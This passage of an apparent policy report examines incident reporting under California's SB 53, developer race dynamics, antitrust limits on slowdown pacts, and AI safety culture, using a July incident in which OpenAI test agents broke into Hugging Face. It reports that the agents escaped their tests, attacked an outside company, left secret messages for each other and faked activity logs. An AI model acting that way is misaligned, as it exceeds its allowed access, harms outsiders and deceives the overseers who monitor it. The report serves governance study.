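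OpenAI took about ten days from the start of the break-in to recognise its role, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by then. The failure came at the first of the four steps, noticing the problem. OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that it was not running that monitoring on these tests.

SB 53 would not have produced an earlier report even if it had clearly applied. It allows 15 days from discovery, so a company that recognised its role on 20 July would have had until 4 August to report, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. A duty to report the signs from late May would have required a report in the first half of June, about a month before the break-in. A short report to the state would not have stopped the agents, but preparing it might have informed the senior staff who did not know about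 the signs on 5 July.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the state laws covered the break-in. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, but only California's law was in force at the time.

| Category | What has to happen | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
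| Access to weights | Someone gets at, changes or removes a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | An autonomous cyberattack, but with limited damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one was hurt |
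| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The first three categories require actual harm. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, an autonomous cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured no one would fall outside all three.

An incident can qualify for the deception category without causing harm, but it must meet all of several conditions, including that the model deceived its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguable because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood report later supplied evidence that they had. Mission Local says it describes agents leaving secret messages for each other and faking parts of their activity logs.

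The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion fits the wording better. They point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and did not plan for an attack on a real company.

They considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in did limited financial damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences somewhat. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said current models make loss of control possible.

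California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the METR and Redwood report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Mission Local's article of 9 September quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

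Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception category is circular. Officials need details to judge whether a model deceived anyone or revealed a greater danger, but the developer doesn't have to supply them until someone has decided that the model did.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

An incident report required only after harm occurs comes too late to warn of that harm, but it can help prevent the next one, for example if other developers learn what to fix from one developer's small accident. It adds much less for the largest disasters, because an attack that kills more than 50 people will be in the news long before the 15-day reporting deadline.

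Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what officials could learn. Developers would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or showed that safety or security measures had failed. The signs from late May would probably qualify both as unexpected and as showing that safety or security measures had failed.

A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm officials with minor reports. An OpenAI employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. To avoid this overload, Arnold and Llerena propose regular summaries for most events and rapid notice for the most severe. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, since a type of event stops being informative once everyone understands it.

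The contents of a report matter as much as its timing. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A regulator would also want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the developer took to notice, whether there had been earlier signs, and what had to change before testing resumed. Some of this takes time to learn. OpenAI added to its first announcement on 28 July, disclosing that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it but doesn't have to.

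### What changed after July

Public pressure led OpenAI to release more information than the law would have required. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how other AI executives were asking for details within days. A month later, OpenAI published its technical report.

However, OpenAI controlled what the outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation that doesn't depend on such terms.

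On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The monitoring duty would address the step that failed in July. But OpenAI would count conduct as an incident only if it could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover agents that attack only their developer's own systems, even though such an attack could be an early warning of attacks on outsiders.

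State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the version his legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and he blames industry lobbying for the change. Both men are defending their own bills. Their claims are plausible, but even with a duty to report, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agents were doing.

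In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defended the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also concluded that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and needs a stronger system for testing companies' claims.

No amendment appears to have passed before the legislature's new session opened in December 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills from the session's first day. AB 1 would have state-assigned evaluators oversee large developers and would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. Both bills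 would give officials new powers to act on the reports they read. A federal bill called FRONTIER would displace the three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### Cost, secrecy and reasons not to look

Writing a report takes staff away from fixing the problem, especially in the first days. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full account once the developer has the incident under control. This burden is a weak objection to the current rules, which require little more than a date and a paragraph from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It will matter more for Illinois's audits.

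Secrecy is a harder problem because publishing a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers exploit an unrepaired software flaw. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish and exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener explained that developers would send their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

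This protection may make companies more candid, but it keeps the information from most of the people who could act on it. If only the developer and the state know what a report contains, journalists can't ask about it and software makers can't repair the flaws it describes. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. Unless the office forwards a report sooner, legislators might not learn about a February 2027 incident until January 2028. Arnold and Llerena propose that states share sensitive reports with the federal government and close allies, and warn software makers about flaws that affect them.

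The most serious objection is that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Its incident deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so poor monitoring delays the deadline. Lawsuits add to the problem because a company's admissions can be used against it, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite its own admissions about events in July.

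Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to avoid looking for risks by requiring them to assess risks as well as report them. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for risk assessments, and would let companies report some findings anonymously or in aggregate. Similarly, American pilots have long been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA and receive some protection from penalties. Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI because so few companies train frontier models that one unusual detail may identify the developer.

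### Which of the five risks disclosure can reduce

| Test risk | What a disclosure could usefully reveal | Who could act on it | What the three state laws provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | How often users in distress get dangerous replies | Parents, courts and consumer regulators | Almost nothing, because they focus on catastrophic risks |
| Misuse by an attacker | New dangerous abilities and attempted attacks | Software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers and police | Test summaries at release, but no duty to report a failed attack |
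| Loss of control inside a developer | Agents that escape tests or deceive staff | Regulators and other developers | Confidential summaries, and incident reports in narrow cases |
| Racing | How much testing each company does before a launch | Rival executives and governments | Published frameworks and release reports |
| Diffuse social harm | Where employers replace staff with AI, and who gains | Legislators | Nothing |

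Disclosure could help most with loss of control, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn what happens inside a developer before release. California's summaries of internal use might have included the signs from May, but the summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they did.

Disclosure would help chatbot users most by revealing patterns. A court may struggle to decide whether a chatbot caused one death, but a regulator who received 500 reports of similar conversations could see that a design feature was dangerous. The adverse event reporting that Guha and colleagues favour would suit this risk better than the three state laws do.

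Disclosure reduces misuse by giving defenders time to prepare, but an attacker won't change his plans because a company published a safety framework. A hospital needs to hear about a model's new hacking ability before criminals have the model, so a report that stays in a state office doesn't help the hospital.

Knowing how many jobs AI has replaced would help legislators design taxes or labour protections, but it would not change employers' reasons for replacing staff. Employers already know how many of their own jobs AI has replaced, and seeing their competitors' figures may persuade them to replace staff faster.

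When companies are racing, mandatory disclosure has a clear advantage over voluntary reporting, which draws the most scrutiny to the most candid company while its rivals stay silent. When KQED wrote about the July incident, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their tests, but other developers may have had the same problem. Requiring every company to report would remove the disadvantage of being candid. But a company that reads its rivals' reports may also learn that they are testing less than it is, and cut its own testing to match.

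## Testing what can slow a race between developers

Developers may race even if all their executives would prefer that everyone test more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. If every developer cuts its safety work, their relative positions stay roughly the same, but the systems they build are more dangerous.

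The argument depends on there being an advantage to coming first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being early. They also note that drug companies profit from reaching the market quickly but don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, they suggest, is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products.

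### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are competing to build a new AI system, and each can be careful or hurry. The prize is worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that hurries beats a careful rival 80 percent of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and a hurried winner 20 percent. A disaster destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a loss of 100, whoever caused it.

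| What they do | Average payoff if a disaster costs each 100 | Average payoff if a disaster costs each 200 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 42.5 each | 37.5 each | 5% |
| One hurries | 47 for the hurrier, 2 for the careful rival | 30 for the hurrier, −15 for the careful rival | 17% |
| Both hurry | 20 each | 0 each | 20% |

The hurrier has an 80 percent chance of winning and keeps the prize in 80 percent of those wins, which is worth 64 on average. The chance of disaster is 17 percent, with 16 points from the hurrier's wins and 1 point from its rival's. A disaster subtracts 100, so the average loss is 17, which leaves the figure of 47.

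With these payoffs, each developer does better by hurrying whatever the other does. It gets 47 instead of 42.5 if its rival is careful, and 20 instead of 2 if its rival hurries. So both hurry and get 20 each, less than half the 42.5 each would get if both were careful. Letting them inspect each other would not help, because a developer that knew its rival was careful would still gain by hurrying.

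Now suppose a disaster costs each developer 200. Stricter liability is one way to raise the cost, at least for the developer at fault. A developer that is sure its rival will be careful now prefers to be careful too, since it gets 37.5 by being careful and 30 by hurrying. But if it expects its rival to hurry, it would rather hurry and get 0 than be careful and lose 15. Being careful is the better choice only if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. The two developers lack verification, a reliable way for each to check that the other is being careful.

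If the other numbers stay the same, verification makes this difference only when each developer would lose between 137.5 and 700 in a disaster. Below that range, a developer does better by hurrying even if it knows that its rival is being careful. Above it, a developer will be careful even if it knows that its rival is hurrying.

Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose a disaster costs 200, but one developer believes that a hurried winner has only a 10 percent chance of causing it. That developer expects a payoff of 54 if it alone hurries and 37.5 if both take care, so it will hurry even if it can watch everything its rival does. Evidence about how dangerous the systems are would influence this developer more than inspecting its rival would.

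### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each developer trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, and loses a lot if nobody does. Each also loses little if it cooperates and a rival does not, and gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.

An instrument can improve one condition and worsen another. Raising the loss from a disaster in the game from 100 to 200 makes exploiting a careful rival less attractive (30 instead of 47) and a full race worse for both developers (0 instead of 20). But it also makes misplaced trust more harmful, because the careful developer now loses 15 instead of gaining 2, which is why the second game depends so heavily on trust.

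Companies cooperate more easily when they compete repeatedly, because a company that rushes one model can expect its rivals to rush their next ones. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast AI progress would weaken this deterrent, since a single round might decide the race.

American nuclear operators tried to regulate themselves by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. American chemical companies tried to do so through a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a federal regulator monitors it and can punish operators. Companies can cooperate in this way and still compete on research and price.

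### More teams and better information

The two-developer game cannot show what happens as more companies join, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has an ability at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

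Two other numbers matter: the range of ability and enmity. Each team draws its ability at random between 0 and a maximum, and a high maximum means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens when every team chooses its best safety level given what the others choose. The results below use their formulas with a maximum ability of 2, twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

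| Enmity | Teams | Risk if no team knows anyone's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes disaster less likely in all these cases. More teams make it more likely, except that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum ability of 5, for example, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

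In the model, development is always safest when teams know no one's ability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. A leader ahead by 0.25 would choose a safety level of 0.25 at full enmity and 0.5 at half enmity. At low ability and low enmity, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

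Public test scores put today's developers close to the case where everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leaders are only a few months apart. But this model deals with information about who is ahead, while the two-developer game deals with information about who is being careful, which can help. A disclosure rule that makes companies prove their precautions could therefore ease a race, while one that mainly reveals their progress could intensify it.

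The model assumes the race has a single finish line, but Askell and colleagues point out that developers may keep racing to stay ahead. It also treats merging teams as a gain for safety and leaves out the power a merged team would hold. The percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies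 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving existing models and training methods, then start the delayed run with better methods.

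The estimate measures only how much later the capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it reduces the risk of misuse by thieves even if the next model arrives on almost the same date. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done this. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have had a gap before the next run anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham.

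If only one developer in the two-developer game is careful, its payoff falls from 20 to 2, while the chance of disaster falls only from 20 to 17 percent. A real delay may achieve more if it convinces rivals that Anthropic would keep to a mutual agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants laws that would apply to every frontier developer. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

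In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated delays to a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

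A cap on research computing might achieve more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that developers then shift computing power from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. The paper roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. California's proposed SB 27 would require similar reports every month. Audits matter more than reports for slowing a race, because rivals have little reason to believe unaudited figures.

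### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. Companies revise these documents often, so the versions now in force may differ.

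A conditional promise can discourage racing, even though these clauses may look like permission to race. In the first version of the game, a developer that hurries alone gets 47 only because its careful rival stays careful. If the rival would notice and start hurrying in time to catch up, the first developer would end up with 20, which is worse than the 42.5 it would get if both stayed careful.

The deterrent works only if developers can see each other's precautions early enough to respond. OpenAI's clause refers to a rival's release, which everyone can see, but by then the rival may have been cutting corners in internal testing for months. A company may also drop a safeguard because it wrongly believes its rival has, which gives the rival a real reason to do the same. A clause that only permits a company to relax its precautions does not oblige it to maintain them while its rivals do.

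### Agreements between companies and antitrust law

Rivals could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a common pace, but American antitrust law limits what they may agree to. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law exists partly because some collective action problems among companies are good for everyone else. In a price war, for example, each company would prefer that all of them keep prices high, and customers benefit because the companies can't agree to do so.

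On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down on its own but object to the companies agreeing to do so, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

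The plaintiffs' complaint relies on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Amodei saying that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that his company would not wait for one. A court would have to decide whether a series of public endorsements amounts to an agreement.

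The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this effort "moat-digging", meaning the building of barriers that protect established companies from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

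An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. The antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed one but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

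An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than an agreement to share safety tests, because its purpose is to limit competition. One of the Chamber's experts cited the 1978 case *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that justification. A slowdown agreement could face the same objection, even if the danger were real.

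Companies could avoid the problem if government set the pace by law, because they would not need a deal with their rivals. A voluntary scheme with government backing is a weaker alternative. In late September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Such audits could give rivals some of the verification they lack, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitments may lose little.

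### Bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026). The magazine thinks the definitions would cover systems already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal has become law.

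Unlike a promise, a legal ban can change the game's payoffs. In the first version, hurrying gains a developer 4.5 against a careful rival and 18 against a hurried one. A penalty of more than 18 that was certain to be imposed would therefore make both developers careful, without either having to trust the other. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 36. A ban that defines the forbidden systems badly, or whose compliance nobody can check, would mostly restrain developers who were willing to comply anyway.

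American law also cannot bind developers in China. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

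They disagree largely about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, slowing down within the United States can't provide enough time, and an international agreement is probably necessary. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei's proposals seem to assume, domestic rules could provide much more of the time needed.

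### Agreements that states can check

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories know the companies from inside, so their account of the pressure carries weight, but the statement does not specify how the tools would work.

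States depend on verification even more than the two developers do, because no court can penalise a state that hurries. A waiting period or a cap on research is harder to check than a limit on large training runs, since the inspector has to know what a data centre's chips are doing. American companies could admit auditors to check this, but a government might refuse to let a rival's inspectors look so closely.

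Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prove that either side had slowed down.

### The case for competition

Competition may also make AI safer. Hospitals and banks have good reason to avoid unreliable systems, so a developer with a better safety record can win their business. In the first version of the game, if buyers raised the prize for a careful winner from 100 to 110, a developer would get 47.25 when both were careful and still get 47 from hurrying alone. A premium of about 10 percent would therefore be enough to keep a developer careful, as long as it trusted its rival to be careful too.

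Buyers need a way to recognise safer systems. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers, auditors, large purchasers and investors could provide this information and put pressure on developers. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs to get better rates. But Tomei and colleagues concede that markets alone can't adequately protect society.

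Competition for staff may also help. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is plausible, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real".

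Market pressure is weakest where the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A customer will notice that a chatbot makes accounting mistakes, but not that the developer's unreleased model has been escaping its tests. Even if the customer knew, much of the danger would be to strangers.

A stronger objection to unilateral pauses is that they hand the lead to less careful developers. The game partly supports this. If the careful developer withdrew from the race, its hurrying rival would always win and the chance of disaster would be 20 percent. The careful developer reduces that chance to 17 percent by staying in and being careful. But in the game, its presence doesn't make the rival go faster, whereas Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front accelerates the whole field.

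Slowing every American company at once might not give China much of an advantage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is strongest while Chinese companies are behind, since they would depend less on American work if they caught up.

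### The five test risks

These instruments address racing more directly than any other risk, and they do so best when they bind all the main competitors and let them verify one another's compliance. A legal waiting period or an audited cap on research could meet both conditions within the United States. A voluntary delay meets neither, although it may make a later agreement easier to reach.

Of these measures, the waiting period is the most useful against loss of control inside a developer because it delays when staff hand research to a new model. Amodei would also give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, to let them check whether safeguards work as described. Those checks could reassure rivals too. However, slowing the race would not prevent carelessness that has nothing to do with competition.

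Slowing frontier AI development gives hospitals and software makers more time to prepare for misuse, but only if every developer with a similar model slows down, including smaller ones that publish their models' weights.

Slowing a race between developers affects chatbot users mostly indirectly. A company under less pressure may spend longer testing conversations before a launch, but a pause in training new models leaves existing products on sale with the same features. Competition may help these users more than slowing development would, since parents can choose a chatbot with better protections if they have reliable information about it.

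For diffuse social harm, delay mainly gives governments time to prepare. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. An agreement among a few companies could add to the harm if it kept newcomers out.

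## Testing what a developer's safety culture can prevent

A slower race gives a developer's staff more time to find problems. Whether they report them, and whether anyone acts on the reports, depends on the company's safety culture.

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the group, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and ensure each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

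Early accounts blamed Chernobyl mainly on operators who broke rules during a test. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group put more weight on the reactor's design and on the institutions responsible for it. Tests in 1983 at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. The designers knew about this flaw, but nobody corrected it or made the danger clear to Chernobyl's operators.

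A company can have a written safety policy without having a safety culture. Its rules may allow any engineer to halt a test, but whether an engineer does so the night before a launch probably depends on what happened to the last person who tried.

A safety culture prevents an accident when someone notices a warning sign and reports it without fear of punishment, and the report reaches a person who has the authority to stop the work and does so. On the evening before the Challenger shuttle's last launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in May did not reach senior leaders before the Hugging Face break-in.

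Fear can make it much less likely that anyone reports a warning sign, even when several people see it. Suppose five engineers see the sign and each has a 50 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one reports it. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 41 percent, and it falls further if they tend to copy one another. If secrecy rules also let only one of them see the logs, it falls to 10 percent.

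### Evidence from older industries

Researchers usually measure safety culture with a questionnaire that asks staff, for example, whether managers act on safety complaints. *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey results from 97 percent of American nuclear plants with performance measures from the industry and its regulator. Plants with better scores tended to perform better at the time of the survey, but the link with performance a year later was less certain.

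*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from many kinds of work. The correlation between a work group's shared view of safety and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that accidents fall by the same amount with every one-point rise in the survey score. For individual workers' views, it was only −0.14. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accidents associated with the survey scores, about 15 percent for groups and 2 percent for individuals.

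A correlation like this does not show that good culture prevents accidents. People who have seen a colleague injured may give their employer lower scores. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's scores better than the scores predicted injuries. A rich company may also have fewer accidents because its equipment is newer, and higher scores because its staff are more contented.

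Experiments give better evidence of cause. *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested giving supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked with workers about safety. Those conversations became more common, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups talked about safety as often as before.

A company that is good at preventing minor injuries can still be bad at preventing disasters. Executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig when it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

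Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI developers, and there are too few frontier developers for a correlation to mean much. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI companies adopt practices from older industries, such as appointing a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that report to the board. They also point out that engineers understand rockets and reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. An AI researcher who sees something odd may therefore be unable to tell whether it is a warning sign.

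### Who can overrule each safeguard

Companies try to support safety culture with formal measures. Most of these measures leave the final decision to the executives they are supposed to restrain.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ignoring a known danger | The company, by publishing a new version |
| Internal review board | Releasing or using a model too early | Usually the chief executive or the board of directors |
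| Protected safety budget | Moving staff or computing power to products | The executives who allocate resources |
| Outside evaluator | Mistaken or misleading self-assessment | The company, by limiting access or ignoring the findings |
| Whistleblower channel | Concealment | The managers who receive the report, unless the employee can also go to an outside authority |

A developer's promise to set aside computing power for safety work is more useful if someone outside the management chain can check each quarter where the computing power went. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that a team working on how to control superintelligent AI would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had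 "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Safety frameworks have similar weaknesses, even without clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Calvin also complains that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

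Internal review boards can act before outsiders know that a model exists. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. But much of the danger of losing control of a model comes earlier, when the developer's own staff start using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use.

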